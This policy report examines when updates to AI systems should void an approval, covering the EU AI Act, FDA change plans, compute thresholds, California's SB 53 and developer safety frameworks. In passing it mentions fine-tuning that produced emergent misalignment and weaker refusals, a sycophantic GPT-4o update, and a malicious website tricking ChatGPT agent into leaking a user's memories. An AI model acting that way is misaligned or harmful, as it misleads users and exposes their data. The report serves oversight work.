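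FDA's reviewers could miss the same error in an ordinary review, since they cannot test everything, but they would see the retrained model's results and could ask for another test. Under a plan, they choose the tests before the model exists. Advance approval is therefore easier to justify when a change has narrow effects and the manufacturer can reverse it quickly. A fresh review of the complete device is safer for changes with broader effects, such as replacing a foundation model.

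## The EU AI Act's test of substantial modification

The EU's AI Act also lets companies plan changes in advance, and it covers AI in hiring, education, credit and other fields besides medicine. A provider must assess a high-risk system before selling it, and again after a *substantial modification*. The Act defines that term for a single change and has no explicit rule for several changes that each fall short of the definition but together make the system very different.

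### The definition

Article 3(23), which the European Commission publishes with the Act's other definitions, applies to changes made after a system is on the market or in use. A change is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

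The intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A provider can therefore change the purpose by rewriting a brochure, even if the software stays the same.

It is harder to tell when a change affects compliance. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for a new assessment after any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Under the article's definition, the change must actually affect compliance. This difference matters for combined changes because a provider often cannot know their joint effect until it has tested them. A plausible risk is enough to require a new assessment under the recital, but under the definition a provider that has not looked for an effect could argue that there is none.

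### Why the first assessment matters so much

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a substantially modified system needs a new assessment even if only its current user will keep using it. Changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Under the recital, the provider must also have assessed them.

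The scope of the first assessment therefore determines how much a provider can change later without another one. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), written by Daniel Schnurr for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, calls the choice of scope strategic. The paper's series received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. CERRE says these companies bear no responsibility for the content, but companies that constantly update AI products would benefit from a narrow definition of substantial modification.

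Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. It could assess the tool only for entry-level shop jobs, or for every kind of job and with yearly retraining within stated accuracy limits. The broader assessment costs more because the company has to show that the tool complies in all those conditions. The narrower one leaves more changes to assess later, and customers who adapt the tool will have to do some of that work.

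This resembles a predetermined change control plan for a US medical device, but the FDA reviews those plans. Under the AI Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, assess their own systems without an outside body. The same company therefore writes the plan, judges whether it is acceptable and later decides whether a change was part of it. Biometric systems may need an outside assessor, and AI in regulated products is assessed under the procedure for that product.

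A provider could also plan two changes without examining them together, such as retraining the hiring tool each year and letting customers choose how many applicants to shortlist. The definition exempts changes that the provider foresaw or planned, so the provider could argue that the combination is exempt too. A stricter reading would exempt only combinations that the first assessment covered. This fits the recital better, since a provider doesn't assess a combination by listing its parts.

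### What a new assessment has to repeat

A new assessment can reuse earlier work. CERRE cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding guidance on EU product rules, under which a company need not repeat tests for aspects that the modification does not affect and has to update the technical documentation only where the modification has an impact.

This reduces the work of re-assessment, but the provider has to work out which aspects are unaffected. If it adds video analysis to the hiring tool, the part that reads CVs may stay the same. But if the tool combines the CV and video scores, the old fairness results no longer apply to its rankings.

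### When the modifier becomes the provider

A customer or other third party can take over the provider's legal duties by changing a system. The European Commission's *Article 25*, as amended in July 2026, lists three ways this can happen:

- They put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- They make a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk.
- They change the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

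In CERRE's example of a changed purpose, a company uses a general-purpose chat system to build a tool that filters CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even if it never alters the underlying model. CERRE finds the case less clear if staff rank candidates by hand and use the chat system only to summarise CVs.

The original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but has to help the new provider. The 2026 amendment states that this help includes sufficient technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. Providers that do not cooperate can now be fined. The duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

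The duty to help arises only once one of the three events has occurred. This part of Article 25 therefore does not entitle a customer to the documentation it would need to judge beforehand whether its planned change, combined with the vendor's latest update, would be substantial. The vendor may also lack information about the customer's changes because, according to CERRE, a third party has no direct duty to tell the original provider that it has modified the system. The Act does require providers of high-risk systems to agree in writing with their suppliers on the information and access they need. Such a contract could include advance notice of updates, but Article 25 does not specifically require it.

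### An update that affects other systems in a hospital

CERRE's hypothetical hospital uses four high-risk systems from different vendors. Each has had its own assessment and performs acceptably alone.

| System | What it does | What it uses from another system |
|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates the risk of death within 30 days and of major complications, to help doctors schedule and plan surgery | Nothing |
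| B | Suggests how much anaesthetic to give during surgery | A's risk rating |
| C | Warns ward staff if a patient deteriorates after surgery | A's risk class, which sets the alarm threshold |
| D | Supports decisions about beds and discharge | C's estimate of the probability of deterioration |

System A's vendor recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But B and C now receive scores that may be outside the range their vendors validated them for, so C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

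For example, suppose C treats patients as high-risk if A puts their risk at 10% or more. C alerts staff when a high-risk patient's breathing rate passes 22 breaths a minute, but waits until 28 for everyone else to avoid overwhelming staff. The old version of A gave one elderly patient a score of 12%. The new version gives her 8%, which is more accurate, so C now waits until her rate passes 28. C's vendor had tested that threshold on patients the old version rated as low-risk, few of whom were like her. If C also underestimates her chance of deteriorating, D may support discharging her too early.

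The Act's definition does not fit any of the four systems well. A's vendor planned the change to A, and the vendors of B, C and D have not changed anything. The hospital may now be using C outside the conditions its vendor specified, but the vendor has not modified C's intended purpose. Someone could argue that the hospital assembled the four systems into one larger system and should answer for it. CERRE concludes that it is not obvious where the modification lies or how to divide responsibility for it.

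Article 72 of the Act helps to some extent by requiring providers to monitor their systems in use, including interactions with other AI systems where relevant. This monitoring could eventually reveal that C's alarms are late, but the hospital could find out sooner by running both versions of A on past patients and counting how many move to a different risk class. If many do, the hospital should ask C's vendor for new tests before installing the update to A.

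### Changes to a hiring system

In another of CERRE's examples, a retail company buys a system that ranks outside applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The company then uses the system to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that judges candidates from video recordings. If the first assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the company the provider.

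CERRE also describes four smaller changes, and does not settle whether any of them would be substantial.

| Single change | Why it may be routine | Why it may be substantial |
|---|---|---|
| The company uses the system for all its vacancies | The software and data stay the same | The assessment covered only entry-level jobs |
| HR retrains the model on the latest 12 months of applications | The data are of the same kind | Performance may shift between demographic groups |
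| HR adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off | It uses settings that the vendor provides | The system may recommend different people |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | The system still does the same job | Its accuracy changes significantly |

The HR department's reconfiguration is a clearer case than these. Promotion is a different use from recruitment in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and CERRE says a move from one listed use to another can be assumed to be substantial. The new use would therefore probably count as a substantial modification by itself. The added data and video strengthen the case, because the company has no evidence of how well the system handles either.

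Combining the four smaller changes is a better test of whether ambiguous changes can add up to a substantial modification. After all four, the system would have a new underlying model and new training data, and would rank people for different jobs with a different cut-off. It would be hard to argue that the accuracy results from the first assessment still applied. But no single change would have been clearly substantial, and two companies would have made the changes between them.

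### Does the fixed baseline already cover accumulation?

Unlike FDA's device guidance, the AI Act contains no instruction for companies to assess their changes in aggregate. Arguably it does not need one, because its definition of substantial modification refers to the initial assessment rather than to the previous version. On this reading, a provider must compare the system with what it originally assessed, so cumulative changes count automatically.

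This argument works well for changes to the intended purpose. If a provider extends a hiring tool from shop jobs to office jobs and then to management, the relevant comparison is always with the purpose it originally assessed, so taking smaller steps makes no difference. The argument also works when a series of small changes ends in a clear breach of a requirement, because the last change then affects compliance even if it was no larger than the others.

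The test is weaker when a system gets worse but still meets its requirements. Suppose the first assessment found that the hiring tool shortlisted qualified women at 96% of the rate for qualified men, and the provider committed to keeping that figure above 80%. Retraining lowers it to 91%, a new cut-off to 86%, and a new underlying model to 81%.

Whether any of these changes is substantial depends on what it means to affect compliance. If it means that the tool no longer complies, none of the changes is substantial, either alone or together. If it means any effect at all, each of them is substantial, and so would be a change that made the tool fairer. CERRE suggests a middle course, in which guidance would ask whether the system's performance is "significantly affected". The answer would then depend on the baseline, because a fall of 15 points since the initial assessment may be significant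 when a fall of five from a single change is not. The definition does not make clear which baseline to use. It refers to the initial assessment when it exempts planned changes, but it also requires the effect to be the "result" of a change, which suggests comparing the system just before and just after that change.

A court could treat a series of updates as one change, which would suit the Act's aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. But a fixed baseline is useful only if someone compares the current system with it, and the definition does not say when to do that. CERRE suggests a separate mechanism for small updates that add up, so it evidently does not regard the question as settled.

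### Splitting changes and delaying repairs

The uncertainty gives providers a reason to split their changes. The hiring tool's provider would have to explain a 15-point fall if it released all three updates together. If it released them a month apart, it could describe each five-point fall as routine, and outsiders might never see the total. It could also keep each update just small enough to seem routine, or turn a controversial change into a setting and leave customers to switch it on.

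Small releases also make faults easier to trace and reverse, so a ban on splitting updates would be a mistake. A rule that measured the total change since the last assessment would still allow small releases, but providers could no longer use them to avoid a new assessment. CERRE also proposes lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial. These lists would make the law more predictable, but without a rule on total change, they could help a provider divide a large update into changes that are each listed as not substantial.

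Frequent assessments, on the other hand, could delay repairs. CERRE warns that a very broad definition could discourage providers from improving their systems. For example, a company that finds its hiring tool unfair to older applicants might leave the fault in place while it prepares a new assessment. The Blue Guide allows companies to treat software updates and repairs as maintenance if the changes do not affect compliance, but repairing an unfair system is meant to improve its compliance.

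CERRE's supporters have a commercial interest in this argument, but the concern is reasonable. How long a repair would be delayed depends partly on who assesses it. The provider of a hiring tool can assess the repair itself and reuse any tests the repair doesn't affect, so the delay may be short. A provider that needs an outside body to assess the repair could wait longer.

If a provider tests a repair by sending some users to an updated version of a live system, the test could count either as research or as deployment of a modified system, which might require a new assessment. The Act has a separate route for testing high-risk systems in real conditions, but it requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved.

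As a compromise, CERRE suggests that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps to implement the Act, could consider checking periodically whether a series of smaller updates had together become a substantial modification. Repairs could continue between checks, much as Feng and colleagues proposed for medical algorithms. The suggestion is more credible because it could create extra work for companies like CERRE's supporters, as CERRE acknowledges. But CERRE does not propose how often to check or what threshold to use, and a harmful combination could remain in use until the next check. Periodic checks of each product would also not solve the hospital's problem unless somebody checked the four systems together.

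### What applies now

In December 2026, providers do not yet have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The definition of substantial modification has formally applied since February 2025, but the requirements it refers to have not. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July according to the National Law Review, postponed them to two dates:

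- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment and education
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

There is therefore no record yet of how providers or regulators apply the test, or of companies splitting changes to avoid it.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". If a provider has lawfully sold one unit by then, it can keep selling the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. Such a system may never have been assessed under the Act, so there may be no assessed version to compare it with. The exemption gives companies a reason to release a system before the deadline and then change it in small steps. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by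 2 August 2030 whether or not their designs change.

EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on substantial modification among the documents the Commission plans to publish. The Commission does not appear to have released them yet. The 2026 amendment requires it to publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, but sets no such deadline for the substantial modification guidelines.

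## Re-review duties for general-purpose and frontier models

The AI Act's test of substantial modification suits high-risk systems better than the general-purpose models that many of them run on. Part of the test is whether a change alters the system's intended purpose, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one, as Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. Regulators and developers have therefore used other triggers for re-review of these models. Some depend on how much computing power the modification uses, some on how much the model's behaviour changes, and others on listed events, such as giving the model new tools.

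### Training compute

Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has to document how it trained and tested the model, among other duties. Another company that modifies the model may also become a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) limit this to modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

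Engineers measure this "compute" in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. They often estimate it as six times the number of parameters in a model times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens would have used about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a modifier would have to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP to become a provider. The table compares this threshold with smaller changes to the same model.

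| Change | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt, tools or scaffolding | 0 | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.000006% |
| Fine-tuning on a billion tokens of refund cases | 6 × 10²⁰ | 0.002% |
| The Commission's threshold | 10²⁵ | 33% |

Betley and colleagues used 6,000 such examples to produce emergent misalignment, and the table assumes 500 tokens for each. To cross the threshold, a company would have to train the model on about 17 trillion more tokens. New tools and prompts add nothing toward the threshold because they involve no training, even if the company connects the model to a payment system and lets it run without supervision.

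The European Commission knows that few modifications currently meet the criterion. Its *General FAQ* explains that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", and that most fine-tuning will not make them providers. This spares small companies a heavy burden. Compute is also a practical trigger, because a company can estimate it before training and nobody has to agree on a test. But the criterion determines who has a provider's legal duties, not whether the modified model is still safe, so a company would be wrong to treat a result below one third as evidence that its model needs no re-review.

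The criterion also refers to the compute used for "the modification", in the singular. If three companies modify a model one after another and each uses 20% of the original compute, the total is 60%, but no single modification exceeds a third. The wording leaves unclear whether to add the three amounts together.

The original provider never crosses the threshold, however much it retrains its own model, because the Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must instead assess and reduce that risk continuously.

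Compute is also becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that recent growth in capabilities has come more from algorithmic progress than from compute, though he considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms keep improving, a company will be able to change a model more each year without exceeding the same fraction of its original compute.

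Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that developers set common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A developer would not cross a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

Pretraining loss may help to pace the development of new models, but it is a poor trigger for reviewing changes to an approved one because it does not reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's post. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Anthropic's test setups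 differed, so small gaps between scores mean little. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, can account for much of the difference. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

### Measured behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider whether a change in behaviour would be a better basis for treating a modified model as new. They wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but it does not represent the Commission's position. They say a developer can test both versions and compare the results, or predict the change in behaviour from the type and amount of modification.

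#### Comparing two versions directly

The developer can start by estimating each version's level in several broad capabilities, which together form its *capability profile*. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend measuring the distance between two profiles by adding up the absolute changes:

d = |change in capability 1| + |change in capability 2| + … + |change in capability *n*|

Mathematicians call this the L1 distance. It is useful for measuring cumulative drift because successive changes add up unless they reverse one another. Suppose four updates each raise a different capability by 0.4. The L1 distance from the original grows from 0.4 to 1.6, so a limit of 1.0 would stop the third update. The same limit on the largest change in any one capability would stop none of them, because that figure stays at 0.4. The L1 distance would also stay at 0.4 if the developer compared each version only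 with the previous one.

A capability profile can miss the changes that matter for safety. In the fine-tuning experiments, models often kept their abilities but refused fewer harmful requests. Such a model could have almost the same profile as the original. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest adding a profile of the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, but leave the details to future work.

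The developer can also compare the two versions' answers to individual questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement), which compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, suppose the original and modified versions each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly, and they give the same answer to 90% of them. If their answers were independent, both would be right 64% of the time. Both would be wrong 4% of the time, and would choose the same wrong answer in a third of those cases. The expected agreement is therefore about 65%, and CAPA is (0.90 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.71. Identical versions that were certain of every answer would score 1. The score shows that the modification changed the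 model's answers, which can't be seen from the accuracy figures alone. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

The choice between these measures depends on what the developer wants to detect. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles for deciding whether a general-purpose model is new, because they capture broad changes and depend less on the choice of questions. An approval for a particular use may need a narrower measure, with questions chosen for that use. If a refund agent becomes worse only at spotting forged receipts, its capability profile may hardly change, but a set of questions about receipts could reveal the problem.

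#### Predicting the change from the modification

Testing every modified model is expensive, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider cheaper *proxy metrics*, such as the cost of the modification, the compute used, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the change (for example, how far the developer compresses the weights). The one-third criterion is one such metric.

Nobody yet knows how well these metrics predict changes in behaviour, and the relationship is unlikely to be simple. A fine-tuning method that uses little compute can have the same effect as one that uses much more, and removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose experiments in which researchers would vary the amount of modification for each method across several models and measure how much the capability profiles change. If the amount of modification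 predicted these changes well enough, a regulator could set a threshold for that amount.

They report no experiments of their own and set no thresholds, which they regard as a policy choice. Their proposed experiments study one modification method at a time. Separate thresholds for fine-tuning and compression would not show what happens when a developer fine-tunes and then compresses the same model.

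Neither approach fully covers a bundle that combines training with new tools. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat better prompts, scaffolding and tool access as changes to the system around the model, but they count training a model to use a tool as fine-tuning. Separating the model from the system around it makes sense for deciding which model a company has provided, but an approver has to judge the whole system as configured.

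Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for setting a reliable upper limit in advance on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. A plan for future changes that allows further fine-tuning should therefore require tests of each resulting model, not just limit the amount of training.

### Listed events in the EU Code of Practice

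The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, applies to models with systemic risk. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter's obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

Before releasing such a model in the EU, a company that has signed the Code must send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The report must also describe "the reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to requiring the company to state the model's validity envelope.

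The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The Code gives five examples:

- One of the conditions in the report has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or access to resources have changed materially, or will do so, for example through further training, additional tools or more computing power during use.
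- The model's use or its integration into AI systems has changed materially, or will do so.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- New developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate, such as much better methods of testing.

These triggers cover far more than training compute. A new tool or an incident at another company can require an update even if the model's weights stay the same. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must repeat the full risk assessment before releasing the change, although it can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

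The Code does not explicitly tell companies to add up small changes, but it does require a company to consider whether its justification still holds, however small the latest change. If ten minor updates have together undermined the justification, the company must update its report. For its most capable models, it must also normally send an updated report every six months. One exception applies if the model's capabilities, propensities and access have not changed since the last report. The word "materially" does not appear in this exception, so a company that has made several small changes to them cannot rely on it.

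Between those updates, the company still decides which changes are material. Suppose one team trains a model to plan longer tasks while another gives it a tool for running code. Each team might reasonably conclude that its own change leaves the justification intact. The Code's wording would require an update if the two changes together undermined the justification, but only if someone at the company had grounds to believe they did. A company could reduce the risk of missing this by listing the combination in its original report, or by setting a limit on total change.

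Customers' changes are harder to cover. Suppose a retailer fine-tunes a general-purpose model and gives it access to payments. The fine-tuning is far too small to make the retailer a provider. The model's original developer would have to update its report if it had grounds to believe that such uses had materially undermined its justification. But the Code is about systemic risks, such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, and a few thousand wrongful refunds would not qualify, so the retailer would have to arrange its own re-review.

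### Disclosure under California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments in the report. The act does not require state approval before a developer releases a model.

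The Act leaves these larger developers to explain in a public framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty if they do not follow that framework. This could work well if a developer compares each new version with the last one it reported on and considers all the changes since then. But a developer could also write a rule that considers each modification separately, or one so vague that almost any decision would comply. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantial modifications, but they do not have to publish a framework that defines them.

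*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the Act's approach. The state trusts developers to design their own methods of managing risk, then gives public bodies the means to verify the results. This makes sense when companies hold most of the expertise and a detailed rule could soon be obsolete. A year after the Act passed, California still had to decide which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect these choices to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. Detail is especially important for combined changes, because an outsider can verify a decision about a modification only if the framework specifies a baseline and a threshold.

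SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP in total, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model can therefore become a frontier model through a series of modifications, even if no single one would be enough.

However, Kaplan's figures suggest that this threshold could exclude some of the most capable models. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, as the Act counts it, those models are not frontier models under the Act, and the duty to report substantial modifications does not cover them. Anthropic can still publish such reports voluntarily. The Act requires a state agency to review its definitions every year, starting by January 2027, so California has an early chance to reconsider the threshold.

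### What developers' frameworks count as a change

The large developers also have their own rules for when to re-evaluate a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the versions in force in November 2025, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Framework | What calls for a new evaluation | Do small changes add up? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | A model that is "notably more capable" than the last fully assessed one, or six months of accumulated improvements | Yes |
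| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 | A new frontier model, a much more capable agent, a significant change in how people can use a model, or an update with unexpectedly large gains | No explicit rule |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | A later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | No explicit rule |

Anthropic's policy had the clearest rule on accumulation. It defined "notably more capable" as a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, judged by automated tests in risk-relevant areas. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as added computing power, so it avoids some weaknesses of a raw compute threshold. If three successive updates each multiply effective compute by 1.6, none comes close to a fourfold increase, but together they multiply it by about 4.1. Because the baseline is the last fully assessed model,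 the third update would require a comprehensive assessment.

The six-month rule covered fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model. Anthropic used calendar time because it could not measure the effect of these improvements precisely. The trigger is crude, since a model can change a great deal or very little in six months, but nobody can avoid it by splitting up the changes. It also allows a harmful combination to remain in use for months if the harm shows up in neither test scores nor incidents. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with a version that relies more on risk reports every three to six months.

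OpenAI's framework is better at recognising changes that do not involve training. It covers significant new features, or a decision to let customers fine-tune a model, if they mean that OpenAI's existing reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. That condition could cover a combination of small changes, because it depends on whether the old evidence still fits the system. But the framework does not require OpenAI to check at fixed intervals, and it covers an incremental update only if the gain in capability is unexpectedly significant.

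Google DeepMind's rule depends on how broadly the company interprets "meaningful" and "material". Under an earlier, more specific version of its framework, from May 2024, the company aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The later wording allows more judgement but makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a new evaluation was due.

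All three frameworks focus mainly on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. They might not have triggered a re-review of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, since it did not clearly increase the capabilities they cover. To detect such changes, a developer needs triggers for behaviour as well as capability.

### Testing the triggers on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It combined two existing products: Operator, which could click and type on websites, and deep research, which could gather and analyse information. The new agent could also run code on its own computer and connect to a user's other accounts. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to use these tools together.

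OpenAI gave the combined product its own risk classification. It treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under the Preparedness Framework, the first release it had treated this way, and activated the corresponding safeguards. The company called the decision a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

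The Code of Practice and SB 53 did not yet apply, but their wording can be tested on this case.

| Trigger | Would ChatGPT agent have required a new review? |
|---|---|
| The Commission's one-third criterion | No, because it applies only when another company modifies the model |
| A limit on the distance between capability profiles | Only if the new training moved the model's profile far enough, since new tools do not count |
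| The Code of Practice | Yes, if the training and tools materially undermined OpenAI's earlier justification |
| SB 53 | Only if the underlying model exceeded the compute threshold and OpenAI considered it new or substantially modified |
| Anthropic's policy 2.2 | Only if test results or the six-month rule called for it |
| OpenAI's framework 2 | Yes, if the agent was a substantial advance in capability |
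| Google DeepMind's framework 3.0 | Yes, if the new capabilities were meaningful |

The triggers that listed tools or new features fit this product best. A company that relied only on a compute trigger could have assembled the agent without considering a re-review, even though the agent could do things that neither earlier product could. Most of the other triggers would still have depended on the developer's judgement.

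The case does not prove that combining the functions raised the risk. OpenAI changed the model and the tools at the same time, and it did not publish a full comparison of the old and new models with and without each tool. Its models were also improving generally, and the following month it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" in biology and chemistry too. The earlier classification may therefore reflect progress in the model more than an interaction between its tools.

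OpenAI addressed one possible interaction between features by launching the agent without ChatGPT's memory, because a malicious website might have tricked the agent into revealing what it remembered about a user. Memory was already available in ordinary ChatGPT, where the model was less exposed to hostile websites and could take fewer actions. Leaving it out of the agent allowed OpenAI to release the other features without first showing that the full combination was safe. If the company later restored memory, the change would be important for the agent's security even though it added only one feature.

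### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Governments can also take a model off the market without using any of these triggers. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both, according to The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

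There is no public evidence that a change to Claude Mythos or Fable prompted the controls. In *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, Zafar (2026) reports that the department never explained them. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, but that label applied to the company, not to a particular version of a model. The episode therefore provides no evidence about whether combined changes should void an approval.

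When a government orders a model withdrawn without giving reasons, other developers cannot tell which capability, safeguard or use to re-examine in their own systems. California, by contrast, gave its grounds when it suspended Cruise's permits, so other operators could check for similar problems. If the withdrawn model returns, its customers cannot tell whether the government accepted the same configuration as before or whether a change to the model or its safeguards helped end the restrictions. If there was such a change, the customers' own tests might no longer apply.

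## How to write an approval that says when it lapses

An approver can state in advance which changes end an approval and what happens next. Several researchers have published designs for such approvals, most since the start of 2026. The designs are largely untested, but a worked example can show where they succeed and where they would miss a dangerous combination of changes.

### Safety cases that change with the system

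Lee and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national research agency CSIRO, propose a template for safety cases called the *continuous-evolution pattern*. After every update, the developer has to defend the claim that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer supports the claim by showing that:

- it followed a formal procedure for making and reversing changes
- safety benchmarks reveal no statistically significant decline from the prior version or from another comparison system
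- safety indicators from live use remain within limits fixed in advance
- someone has checked and approved the updated safety case.

The pattern builds on earlier ideas for *dynamic safety cases*, such as Dynamic Safety-Case Management Systems, which revise the safety case as the product changes. The pattern's main strength is that the developer must make the safety argument again after each update rather than assume the old one still holds.

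The comparison with the prior version is a weakness because it lets small declines accumulate. Requiring "no statistically significant decline" makes this worse, since small declines are rarely significant in a small test. Suppose the refund agent handles 95% of claims correctly, and three updates each lower its accuracy by three percentage points. If the retailer tests each version on a fresh sample of 200 claims, none of the three declines would be significant at the usual 5% level. All three updates would pass, leaving the agent at 86%. Comparing the final version with the approved one would show a significant decline, even with samples of that size.

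The approval could instead require the developer to show that any decline from the approved version is smaller than a stated margin. A small test would then count against the update, because it could not rule out a larger decline. Lee and colleagues' case study of a tool for evaluating government tenders uses a different pattern, so it provides no evidence of how well this one works.

### Certificates that can be revoked

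In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes a digital certificate for each use of an AI system. To obtain one, the system must meet a threshold for each of five qualities: risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. The certificate states the permitted scope and conditions, the version of the policy the assessor applied, an expiry date and whether it is still in force. A hospital or insurer could look up the certificate before relying on the system.

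There are four grounds for suspending or revoking the certificate:

- a serious incident occurs
- the evidence turns out to be inaccurate or incomplete
- the system changes beyond its approved scope
- a regulator changes the thresholds.

Each certificate contains a digital fingerprint of the evidence, so any later alteration can be detected, but the fingerprint doesn't show that the evidence was any good. The ground that matters most for combined changes is also the least developed, because Saparning gives no method for deciding when several small changes have taken a system beyond its scope. The proposal has a single author and reports no trial.

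### Evidence that lists what it depends on

Each entry in Srivastava's Evidence Validity Register links a claim to the test that supports it. The entry also records the test's exact configuration and conditions, its date and owner, when someone must review it and, optionally, when it expires. It lists the components that the evidence depends on and rates each as critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, the response depends on that rating and the size of the change. If the component is critical, a patch requires a review, a minor change requires a retest, and a major change invalidates the evidence. If it is relevant, a patch has no effect, a minor change requires a review, and a major change requires a retest. If it is peripheral, only a major change requires a review, and smaller changes have no effect.

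Evidence marked for a retest can support the existing approval until a stated deadline, but it cannot support new decisions or wider powers for the system. If the approval depends on that evidence, the approver must also review the approval.

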